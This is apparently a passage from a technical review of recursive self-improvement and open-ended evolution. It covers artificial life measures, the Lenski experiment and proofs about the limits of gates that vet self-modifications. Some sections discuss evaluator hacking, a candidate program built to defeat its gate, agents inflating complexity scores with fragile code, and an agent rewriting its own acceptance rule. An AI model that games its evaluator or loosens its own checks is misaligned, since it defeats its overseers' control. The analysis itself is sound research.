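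METR's findings led some observers to expect faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that bottlenecks or mistaken estimates could delay it. He notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The extrapolation assumes that AI's contribution keeps rising. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ stayed at 0.5, the pace would level off at twice its old value.

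Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to METR's measurements. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people several months. They call this projection tentative. Even if it proves correct, the reproduction number could stay below 1, because AI that finishes months of human work in a day may still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

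## Open-ended evolution: definitions, measures and the record

A loop can keep improving without producing anything new in kind. An AI system that halved the cost of the same tasks every year would rise forever on Burtsev's scale, but its list of tasks would never grow. Life on Earth, by contrast, has produced cells, multicellular bodies, eyes and wings over about four billion years, and most scientists believe it can still produce new forms. Researchers call this open-ended evolution. Much of the work on it comes from artificial life, a field that studies living systems by building imitations of them, usually in software.

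### One agent under several definitions

Suppose an agent writes a program that adds 1 to any number, then one that adds 2, then one that adds 3, and never stops. Every program is new, but they are all very similar.

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions, some of which count this as open-ended. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) required only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals that could realistically exist, and the adding agent easily meets that requirement. Ruiz-Mirazo and others (2008) required that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. The agent barely meets this one, because larger numbers take longer to write down. The number in its program grows from about 20 bits at the millionth program to 21 at the two-millionth.

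Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, set a higher standard. They distinguish four things that a system might keep generating:

- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
- changes in the capacity to evolve
- major transitions, in which separate reproducers merge into a larger one, as cells did in animals
- changes in meaning, such as the shifting use of tags on websites

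The word "interesting" is meant to exclude cases like the adding agent. Packard and colleagues admit that it is vague and subjective, but they show why some such word is needed. A simple system built by Hintze produces different entities forever, but they are all statistically very similar.

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, classifies novelty by how much the description of the system has to change, rather than by how interesting the novelty is. Exploratory novelty fits the existing description, such as a new vertebrate species with one more vertebra. Expansive novelty needs a new description but no new concepts, such as walking on legs in a simulation whose creatures had only slithered. Transformational novelty needs a new concept, such as flight. A system is open-ended in one of these senses if it keeps producing adaptive novelty of that kind.

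The adding agent only changes a number, so it is at most exploratory, and only if the new programs are useful for something. A program that multiplies might count as expansive, but it would be exploratory if the original description had covered all of arithmetic, so the classification depends on who wrote the description.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, leave the judgement to an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artefact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if

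$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later on. It is learnable if

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so seeing more of the history always helps. An open-ended system has both properties.

An observer who has spotted the adding agent's pattern can predict every later program exactly, so the agent isn't novel. Picking the numbers at random from 1 to 1,000 wouldn't make it novel either, because once the observer learned that all of them are equally likely, later programs would be no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about a television that shows random noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, each new channel is a surprise, but watching the old ones doesn't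 help the observer predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable. The researchers count AlphaGo as open-ended within Go because it kept finding strong moves during training that human experts didn't expect, and players who studied those moves got better at beating it.

Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. A series of aircraft designs is novel but not learnable for a mouse, both novel and learnable for a student of aerospace engineering, and not novel for a being that already knows everything about aircraft. A system can also be open-ended for a limited time, such as a month.

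Taken literally, the novelty condition is easy to satisfy. Errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on meet it, although they never reach 2. The learnability condition is stricter, because a single artefact that teaches the observer nothing violates it. A practical test would have to look at trends instead.

### Counting what survives

The oldest widely used measure does not depend on an observer's judgement. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) attach a counter to each component of a system, such as a genotype or a family of species, and increase it by one for every time step in which the component exists. Diversity is the number of components present, and mean activity is the average of their counters. If four components have lasted 50, 20, 5 and 1 steps, diversity is 4 and mean activity is 19. A third statistic, new activity, covers components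 that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

A component can also last through luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" next to the real system. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death and the mutation rate, but it chooses at random who reproduces and who dies. Subtracting the shadow's activity leaves the part due to selection. They then sort systems into three classes:

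| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. Depending on its settings, Echo showed no activity or bounded activity. Only the fossil record, with 7,111 families in the larger of two data sets, showed unbounded activity. That result is less secure because fossils have no shadow run, so the researchers assumed that a family must have been well adapted to leave fossils. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which makes diversity seem to grow.

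Under this test, a quantity counts as "unbounded" only if it grows at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew like the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass any number. Since no experiment runs forever, researchers have to judge the trend from a finite graph. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues say that earlier studies seem to have done this by checking whether the line looked flat. They recommend fitting curves with and without an upper limit and comparing the fits.

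The statistics can also make stability look like progress. If selection preserves one component forever in a population of 100 while the other 99 come and go, mean activity rises by 0.01 per step without end, even when nothing new appears. Channon proposed using the median instead of the mean before applying a revised version of the test in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. The median avoids this problem until more than half of the components are permanent.

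An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would cause a different error. It never deletes an agent, so diversity and the counters keep growing. Without a shadow run, the archive would look open-ended even if every agent in it were useless. A shadow that also kept everything would grow just as fast, so subtracting its growth would leave nothing, even if the real agents were improving. For such systems, counting how often the loop uses an agent as a parent would make more sense than counting how long it has stored the agent.

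Researchers have tried to fool the test. Dolson and colleagues, citing Maley (1999), say it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the top class without matching anyone's idea of open-endedness. Stout and Spector later tried deliberately unlifelike systems on the revised version but could not fool it. They found that with simple scoring rules, a system could produce many new components or long-lasting ones, but not both.

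Every version still requires researchers to define the components before counting them, so the count can miss a component of an entirely new kind, which is the most interesting case.

### The MODES measures

Dolson and colleagues split open-endedness into four quantities. They replace the shadow run with a simpler filter, which counts a genome only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. They also blank out each site of the genome in turn and call the site informative if fitness falls.

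| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Change | Surviving genomes that were absent from the previous sample |
| Novelty | Surviving genomes that have never appeared before |
| Complexity | Informative sites in the most complex surviving genome |
| Ecology | How many types share the population, and how evenly |

Comparing change with novelty exposes cycling, because a population that keeps returning to old forms changes without producing anything novel.

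This happened in tests on NK landscapes with 20-bit genomes. When the researchers rewarded rare genomes, change stayed high, but novelty ended no higher than in the standard setting, where all runs but one had stopped producing it. Only a higher mutation rate kept novelty going, and this result shows how the measure can mislead. Without selection, a population of 200 takes a median of 400 generations to descend from a single ancestor, but the filter only required lineages to last 200 generations. With frequent mutations, drifting lineages therefore lasted long enough to count as novel, while complexity fell.

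The complexity measure makes a program that fails when any line is missing seem more complex than one with built-in safeguards, so an agent could raise its score by writing fragile code.

### Counting solved environments

When a system invents its own tasks, researchers can count how many of them it goes on to solve. This measure suits POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with walkers. The count excludes repeats and impossible courses.

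A new task can be a trivial variation of an old one, such as an obstacle course with a gap one millimetre wider. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues call the inability to measure which tasks are interesting an Achilles heel of the field, because countless tasks are learnable but not worth learning. They propose using a model of what humans find interesting, which brings back the observer's judgement.

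A large task space makes the problem worse. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world, could draw on 25 billion task variants. Solving one new variant per second would keep the count rising for almost 800 years. Yet Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's behaviour became less novel after about a month of training.

### Tierra and Avida

In Thomas Ray's Tierra, short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Early runs produced a rich variety of programs, including parasites that used other programs' code. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tested whether these programs also became more complex.

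He measured complexity by counting how many different programs behave the same way. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without affecting its behaviour, its complexity is 60. To compare behaviour, he pitted programs from a run of six billion instructions against each other in pairs. He found 26 distinct types, five of which are shown in the table.

| Appeared after | Length | Complexity |
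|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 70.0 |
| 359 million instructions | 236 | 63.8 |
| 2,434 million | 198 | 39.4 |
| 3,321 million | 397 | 34.3 |
| 5,104 million | 38 | 26.2 |

None of the later types was more complex than the original 80-instruction program. Genomes grew to as many as 526 instructions, partly because Standish gave longer programs more processor time so that length would be no handicap. Most of the added code did not affect behaviour. The result comes from one run, but it shows that code growth is poor evidence of growing complexity. The same applies to agents that keep adding to their own scaffolds.

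Avida is a similar system that can also reward programs for carrying out logical operations. Dolson and colleagues ran it 30 times in each of several settings. Without rewards, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, probably because shorter code copies itself faster. With rewards, complexity was still rising when the runs ended, but novelty declined slowly in the same runs, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find.

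### Geb

Geb was the first artificial system to pass Bedau's test. Its agents live on a 20-by-20 grid, and each has a small neural network that grows according to its genes. The system has no score. An agent's success depends on whether it mates and whether another agent kills it, so what it takes to survive changes as the other agents evolve. Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test and changed how it corrects for the shadow run. Geb passed the revised test too.

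However, Geb's world holds at most 400 agents, and each network has at most 20 neurons. Passing the test means only that no limit appeared during the run. Packard and colleagues describe a later study in which Channon raised the world size and the neuron limit together. The maximum complexity of the agents increased, but only logarithmically, so each doubling added about the same amount. Growth of this kind has no upper limit, but the computation it requires soon becomes very large.

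Packard and colleagues concluded that no artificial system had come close to the open-endedness of life, and that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

### Bacteria in flasks

The best biological comparison is an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from a single ancestor. The bacteria have since passed 60,000 generations. Researchers can compete later generations with the ancestor to measure how much fitter they have become. Wiser and others (2013) asked whether fitness, with the ancestor's set to 1, is approaching a limit. They compared two curves:

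$$1+\frac{at}{t+b} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1+ct)^d.$$

The left-hand curve levels off at $1+a$, while the power law on the right has no upper limit. The power law fitted better.

The bacteria may still be improving slowly. If $d$ were 0.1, for example, each doubling of fitness would eventually take about a thousand times as many generations as had already passed. Under Bedau's criterion, if applied to fitness, this growth would count as bounded because it is slower than linear. A power law that fits for 60,000 generations might also stop fitting later.

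Rising fitness isn't enough to establish open-endedness, because it could come entirely from refining old abilities. Other findings provide some of the missing evidence. In several populations, a type's success depends on how common it is, and in one case different types live on different resources and on each other's by-products. Dolson and colleagues argue from such published findings that the experiment shows change, novelty and ecology, but they didn't compute the MODES measures. Complexity is harder to assess in a living cell than in a program.

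### Proposed conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

- Individuals must satisfy some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
- New kinds of individual must create new ways to satisfy it.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
- The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

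Soros tested all but the last of these in 2018 in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its inhabitants are coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their colour. They then settle there and alter the colours that later circles encounter. When she removed any one of the three conditions, change and novelty declined, which Dolson and colleagues consider strong evidence that all three are necessary in Chromaria. The experiment doesn't show that other worlds need them, or that meeting them is enough.

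The Darwin Gödel Machine meets some of these conditions. Its rule that an agent must still be able to edit code is a minimal criterion, and programs can be almost arbitrarily complex. But the benchmark tasks stay the same, so a new agent creates no new ways for others to succeed. Systems that evolve tasks or opponents come closer to meeting all the conditions.

Taylor argues that conditions on populations and reproduction explain only exploratory open-endedness. For the other two kinds, he looks at the parts that make up individuals and the laws of their world. It helps if parts can act in several domains, such as chemistry, movement and light, and if some parts connect these domains. For example, a light-sensitive molecule lets an organism that responded only to chemicals start responding to light. It also helps if parts can combine to produce abilities that none of them has alone, because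 on this view better selection can't make up for parts whose combinations add nothing new.

### Why artificial systems level off

These ideas lead to rival explanations for the plateaus. One is that the world is too small, which is consistent with Geb, where agents became more complex in larger worlds. In Avida, however, quadrupling the population from 500 to 2,000 had little effect on change, while rewarding logical operations turned a plateau in complexity into a steady rise. At least over this range, the environment mattered more than population size.

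The runs may also be too short. Standish notes that his Tierra run wasn't especially long, and that useful complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused code. This explanation is hard to refute, because a longer run is always possible. But a longer run can't help once a system has used up its possibilities. An NK landscape with a 20-bit genome, for example, has only about a million variants, so running it for longer brings it closer to having no new ones left.

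Standish prefers a third explanation, that organisms in Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. The rewards in Avida are evidence for this, although organisms eventually exhaust a fixed list of rewards too. Geb avoids a fixed list because its agents are each other's environment, but its complexity still grew only slowly with the size of the world.

Finally, the representation may be unable to express new kinds of things. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings can describe. Taylor points out that a fixed space can be so large that evolution couldn't exhaust it in the lifetime of the universe. Such a system can keep producing exploratory novelty indefinitely in practice, but its size alone doesn't give it new kinds of parts.

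Researchers could separate these explanations by relaxing one limit at a time in a system that has levelled off. Space was the constraint if a larger world restarts growth, and the representation was the constraint if only a new kind of part restarts it. Some systems may need several changes at once. AdA, for instance, mastered a wider range of environments with a larger network and also with more tasks.

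### Language-model systems

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for an observer who can learn the same data, because the observer will eventually run out of things to learn. The argument doesn't rule out open-endedness in a loop built around such a model, since the loop can combine ideas in new contexts and check the results against the world.

The measurements so far are limited. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper has "open-ended evolution" in its title, but its main results are benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. The closest thing to a novelty count is Gurkan and colleagues' finding that language-model mutations usually return to known program structures. Their chains had no selection, so they resemble a neutral shadow without a run with selection to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues' Core War runs included selection, but behaviour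 changed less and less from round to round.

The simulated market from the first section has both parts of Bedau's design, since its control runs work much like a neutral shadow. But with 20 agents, diversity could never exceed 20, and 25 rounds are too few to show a long-term trend. None of these results amounts to passing a test of open-endedness, and Soros and colleagues found in 2024 that the field had no agreed quantitative measure of it.

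Researchers could apply the definition by Hughes and colleagues to a self-evolving coding agent by training a separate model, the observer, on the agent's first 20 versions and measuring how well it predicts versions 30, 40 and 50. If the agent keeps producing novelty, the observer's errors should be larger for later versions, and training it on versions 21 to 25 as well should reduce those errors. The test would need a control with randomly chosen parents, since random edits can also make a program harder to predict. It would also need observers of different strengths, because a strong observer may predict versions that a weak one cannot.

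## What can be proved about the limits

Experiments end, so they can't show that a system will keep producing new things forever. A theorem can settle the question, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Some of the best-known limits are so distant that no real agent will reach them.

### Repetition and information in closed systems

A deterministic system with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input has $2^n$ possible states. Within $2^n$ steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats, because the same state always has the same successor. A system with 3 bits repeats within 8 steps. One with 300 bits could take up to about $2 \cdot 10^{90}$ steps, and an ordinary laptop has billions of bits. A computer without outside input therefore can't produce novelty forever, but there is no reason to expect it to repeat within any observable time. Most self-evolving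 agents do get outside input, such as new tasks, random numbers and test results.

Another limit concerns information. The algorithmic complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. To print the state $M_t$ of a closed system after $t$ steps, a program needs only the system's rule $S$, its starting state $M_0$ and the number $t$. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil use this to derive a bound that amounts to

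$$K(M_t) \le K(S) + K(M_0) + K(t) + \text{constant}.$$

Writing down the number of steps $t$ takes about $\log_2 t$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A trillion steps therefore add about 40 bits, and a trillion trillion add about 80.

A closed system can learn something worth knowing despite limits on its algorithmic complexity, because this measure ignores running time. A short program can contain the rules of Go and an instruction to find the best move by checking every possible game. Perfect play therefore has low complexity, although no computer could finish running the program. AlphaZero started from little more than the rules and random numbers, and training turned it into a player that finds strong moves in seconds.

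Complexity can also rise without benefit. An agent that copies a million coin flips into its notes gains about a million bits of complexity but no ability. Charles Bennett's "logical depth" separates this kind of complexity from the useful kind by measuring how long a computer needs to produce an object from a nearly shortest description. The coin flips are shallow because their shortest description is the list itself. A table of the best moves in Go is deep if there is no shortcut for computing it. The bound does rule out learning facts that the starting state doesn't determine, such as the result of an experiment outside the system.

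### A part that outlasts its own limit

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) defines open-ended evolution for finite systems. The definition relies on the fact that an organism isn't a closed system, even if the universe is. The paper divides a system into an "organism" and an "environment" and compares the organism with an isolated one of the same size. The organism's evolution is unbounded if its states, or the rules that govern them, go longer without repeating than those of any isolated organism could. It is innovative if no fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. Open-ended evolution requires both.

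One example has six states and two rules, and the environment determines which rule applies at each step. An isolated organism would repeat within six steps. One sequence repeats after five steps, but neither rule alone could produce it, so it is innovative without being unbounded. Another repeats only after 13 steps and is both innovative and unbounded.

The whole system still has to repeat. If the organism has 3 bits and the environment has 5, the organism alone repeats within 8 steps and the two together within 256. "Unbounded" therefore means exceeding the smaller limit, not continuing forever. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) points out that the definitions don't require growing complexity.

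Even a lamp on a weekly timer can pass this test. Under a fixed rule, a lamp either settles into one state or alternates between on and off, so it repeats within two steps. A timer that turns the lamp on only for Monday, Tuesday and Thursday makes it repeat every seven days. No fixed rule produces this sequence, because a rule that keeps the lamp on from Monday to Tuesday would keep it on for Wednesday too.

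The definitions are more useful for comparing mechanisms. Adams and colleagues applied them to cellular automata, which are rows of cells that hold 0 or 1 and change according to their neighbours. The rule for these changes is normally fixed, but they let it vary in three ways. Open-endedness was most common when the rule depended on the system's own state, and it persisted in longer rows only in that case. They compare this to a biological cell, where genes produce proteins that switch other genes on and off. Agents that rewrite their own editing procedure have similar feedback, but the experiment doesn't show whether it has the same effect in those agents.

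### A test in random networks

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, compared more mechanisms. Each node in such a network is on or off, and it looks up its next value in a random table according to the values of a few other nodes. Biologists use these networks as simple models of genes, with each recurring cycle of states representing a type of cell. The researchers simulated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes for a million steps at each level of connectivity. They scored a run of $T$ steps by

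$$\Omega(T) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_j d_j k_j,$$

where $k_j$ is the length of the $j$-th cycle and $d_j$ is the time the network spends in it.

Ordinary networks scored close to zero, because each settles into a single cycle. When nodes had few inputs, the highest scores came from networks that occasionally switched at random between two sets of tables. With more inputs, letting some table entries depend on whether certain other nodes were on worked better. The switching networks' scores also fell to near zero when nodes updated in random order and varied more in their number of inputs. The researchers conclude that state-dependence is necessary but not sufficient for open-ended dynamics. Its necessity is doubtful, because the random switching didn't depend on the network's state and still gave the highest scores when nodes had few inputs.

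The score also measures variety poorly. A network that spends a million steps in one 100-step cycle scores 0.0001, the same as one that spends 100,000 steps in each of ten such cycles. High scores come from long cycles, and the scoring program can greatly overstate a cycle's length. When a network moves from a new state to one it has already visited, the program takes the cycle's length to be the time since that earlier state first appeared. If a network moves from a new state back to its first state at step 500,000, then stays among already visited states for another 400,000 steps, it scores at least 0.2, even if it has visited only a few hundred different states in the whole run.

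López-Díaz and colleagues prove that in a fixed finite network the score eventually falls to zero, since after $T$ steps it can't exceed $2^N/T$ for $N$ nodes. With 100 nodes this takes more than $10^{30}$ steps, so they present the score as a measure for finite runs only. The networks are decidable, because a computer could in principle list all their states and work out everything they can do. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem about undecidability that inspired it.

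### Adaptation that no algorithm can pick out

That theorem comes from the same paper by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues as the information bound. It concerns strong open-ended evolution, their term for complexity that keeps growing without large drops. The condition on drops excludes a program that prints every possible string in order, because the program keeps returning to simple strings even though it eventually prints strings of any complexity.

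The measure of complexity must also give random strings a low value. Sophistication is one such measure. It splits a nearly shortest description of an object into a program, which holds the object's regularities, and data for it to read, and counts only the length of the program. A million coin flips have low sophistication because the program only has to copy its data. The theorem also covers two related measures, coarse sophistication and a version of logical depth.

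A state is adapted if a short program can compute the environment from it. For example, such a program might compute the location of food from an organism's genes. The theorem applies to systems that reach adapted states infinitely often, and its proof is roughly as follows.

1. Suppose an algorithm could compute when each adapted state occurs. Together with the system's rule, it would form one fixed program that turns the number $i$ into the $i$-th adapted state.
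2. This program would hold all the structure, and $i$ would be mere data. Whenever $i$ looks random, the sophistication of the $i$-th adapted state is at most the program's length plus a term that grows like $\log \log i$.
3. Random-looking numbers never run out, so the complexity of the adapted states would keep falling back to this low level.

If the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no such algorithm exists, and no algorithm can list infinitely many adapted states without mistakes. This also rules out an automatic evaluator that recognises adapted states as they appear, never makes a mistake and never stops finding more, because its output would be such a list.

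The theorem doesn't show that undecidability produces open-endedness. Undecidable behaviour is common among computer programs, most of which don't evolve. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible states, so it doesn't strictly apply to a physical computer. The only example of strong open-ended evolution that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give, a version of Chaitin's evolving programs, needs an imaginary halting oracle, so a computer couldn't run it. They conjecture that a similar limit holds for every suitable measure of complexity, but acknowledge that Bennett's original logical depth may be an exception.

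### Why no gate is perfect

A similar limit applies to a single step of self-improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates, which are programs that read the current agent $p$ and a candidate $q$ and must always either accept or reject $q$. A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

To show that no perfect gate exists, they use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0, including when it never stops. Let $p$ be a program that scores 0. The candidate $q$ runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$ and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

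$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q.\end{cases}$$

If the gate accepts $q$, it has accepted a program no better than $p$, and if it rejects $q$, it has missed an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that $q$ can contain the description of itself that it passes to the gate. The authors acknowledge that Rice's theorem already implies that no perfect gate exists. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and they extend the argument to easier tasks.

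For example, a search procedure might only have to find one improvement in any list that contains one. It still fails on a list made up of copies of $p$ and one program that scores 1 unless the search picks it. Random decisions don't help either. If a gate flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could try every sequence of flips and follow the majority, and that program would be a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate that defeats it harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

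Time limits remove the paradox. Suppose an answer counts only if the program gives it within $T$ steps, and the loop considers a fixed number of candidates. A gate can then run each candidate for $T$ steps and compute its timed score exactly. The candidate $q$ must run the gate before it can answer, but the gate takes more than $T$ steps. $q$ therefore runs out of time and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it.

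The timed score can still be a misleading guide for the loop. In one of the paper's constructions, shown in the table for ten tasks, each update makes one task fast and breaks another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that measures the timed score without error accepts all five updates, although the agent ends up solving half as many tasks, without any attempt to cheat. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

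The impossibility theorem rules out only a gate that is right about every possible program. It doesn't show that self-improvement fails or that automatic gates are useless. Missing $q$ may not hold the loop back, because a program that just outputs 1 is equally good and the gate can accept it. The paper calls the construction the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, but in practice an agent can exploit a missing test without containing a description of itself or the gate. The theorem covers only computable procedures, so it doesn't apply to gates that consult a human, but that doesn't make human judgement reliable.

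### What the Gödel machine gives up

A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything, but each approach allows the other error. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a more useful version of the first approach. It accepts only rewrites that it has proved will raise its expected utility. If its axioms are true and its proof checker works, it never accepts a rewrite that doesn't.

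Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list every proof, and so every provable improvement, but no computer can list every real improvement, because confirming that $p$ scores 0 may require confirming that $p$ runs forever.

One example uses Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let $p$ search for an exception and output 1 if it finds one, and let $q$ output 1 immediately. Then $q$ is an improvement exactly when the conjecture is true. The gate cannot accept $q$ until someone proves the conjecture, although switching to $q$ would do no harm whether the conjecture is true or false.

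In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined a related problem with trusting a successor, called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent that acts only on proofs wants to build a successor that does the same. To trust the successor in general, the agent would want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. It can't do this if both use the same proof system, because by Löb's theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

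The Gödel machine remains possible despite these limits, and infinitely many improvements are still provable. The practical difficulty is finding useful proofs about how a rewrite will perform in an uncertain world, which is one reason current agents rely on tests.

### Why learning needs limited capacity

A change can pass its tests because it happens to fit the test data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a learner that modifies itself is still guaranteed to generalise to new examples. They use a strict standard called distribution-free learnability. For any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples must be enough to get that close to the best available predictor, whatever source the examples come from.

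Whether this is possible depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of predictors, which is the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. Threshold rules, which answer "yes" to every number above some cut-off, have VC dimension 1. They can give one point either label, but none of them can answer "yes" to a smaller number and "no" to a larger one. If the sign of a polynomial of degree up to $d$ determines the answer, the VC dimension is $d+1$.

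A self-modifying learner can also change the set of predictors it chooses from. Wang and colleagues prove that it keeps distribution-free learnability if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each set separately isn't enough, because each could contain a single predictor and together they could still include every possible one.

Suppose an agent raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves the fit. If coin flips determine the labels of ten different points, a polynomial of degree 9 can match all ten, but it will still mislabel about half of all new points. If the degree can grow without limit, the agent can fit any number of random labels this way and wrongly count the better fit as progress.

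Their "Two-Gate" rule prevents this. The capacity gate accepts only predictors from a set fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most $K$. The validation gate compares errors on separate data and requires

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is chosen so that, with high probability, every allowed predictor's measured error is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. The guaranteed gain is $\tau$. The factor of 2 covers the case where the old predictor's measured error is too high and the new one's is too low.

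For example, suppose the highest allowed degree is 9, so $K = 10$, and there are 10,000 validation examples. The margin $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure. If $\delta = 0.05$ and the unspecified constant is set to 1 for illustration, $\varepsilon$ is 3.6 percentage points. If $\tau$ is 1 point, an edit must lower the measured error by at least 8.2 points. The current predictor has an error of 30%.

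| Candidate | Degree | Measured error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25% | Rejected, gain too small |
| B | 7 | 20% | Accepted |
| C | 12 | 15% | Rejected, degree too high |

Given the margin, B's true error is at most 23.6% and the current predictor's is at least 26.4%, so B is better. A may well be better than the current predictor too, but the data aren't enough to guarantee it.

This safety comes with an early plateau. Once the measured error falls below 8.2%, no further edit can pass, and a run that starts at 30% can accept at most three edits. To accept gains of 3 points, the agent would need about 130,000 validation examples. The acceptance rule in the first section stalls for a similar reason.

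The rule also gives no protection if the agent can rewrite it, since raising the degree limit or lowering the margin would let the agent accept more edits. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the gate stay fixed or that every change to it preserve the limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved how to protect the mechanism that enforces this requirement.

The theorem concerns the worst possible source of data, so it does not predict that agents with growing capacity will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than such bounds imply. They also construct an agent whose series of edits destroys its own ability to learn, but its utility function directly rewards higher capacity.

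For real agents, the amount of data matters more than whether capacity is finite or infinite. If a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input and its scaffold can't exceed one megabyte, there are about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible scaffolds. The system's VC dimension on yes-or-no questions is therefore at most about 8 million, so it is learnable under the theorem. But with the same formula and constant, guaranteeing a margin of 10 points would take about 800 million validation examples, while the Darwin Gödel Machine chose its agents using at most 200 tasks. The guarantee also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, so it doesn't apply to agents that invent their own tasks as they evolve.
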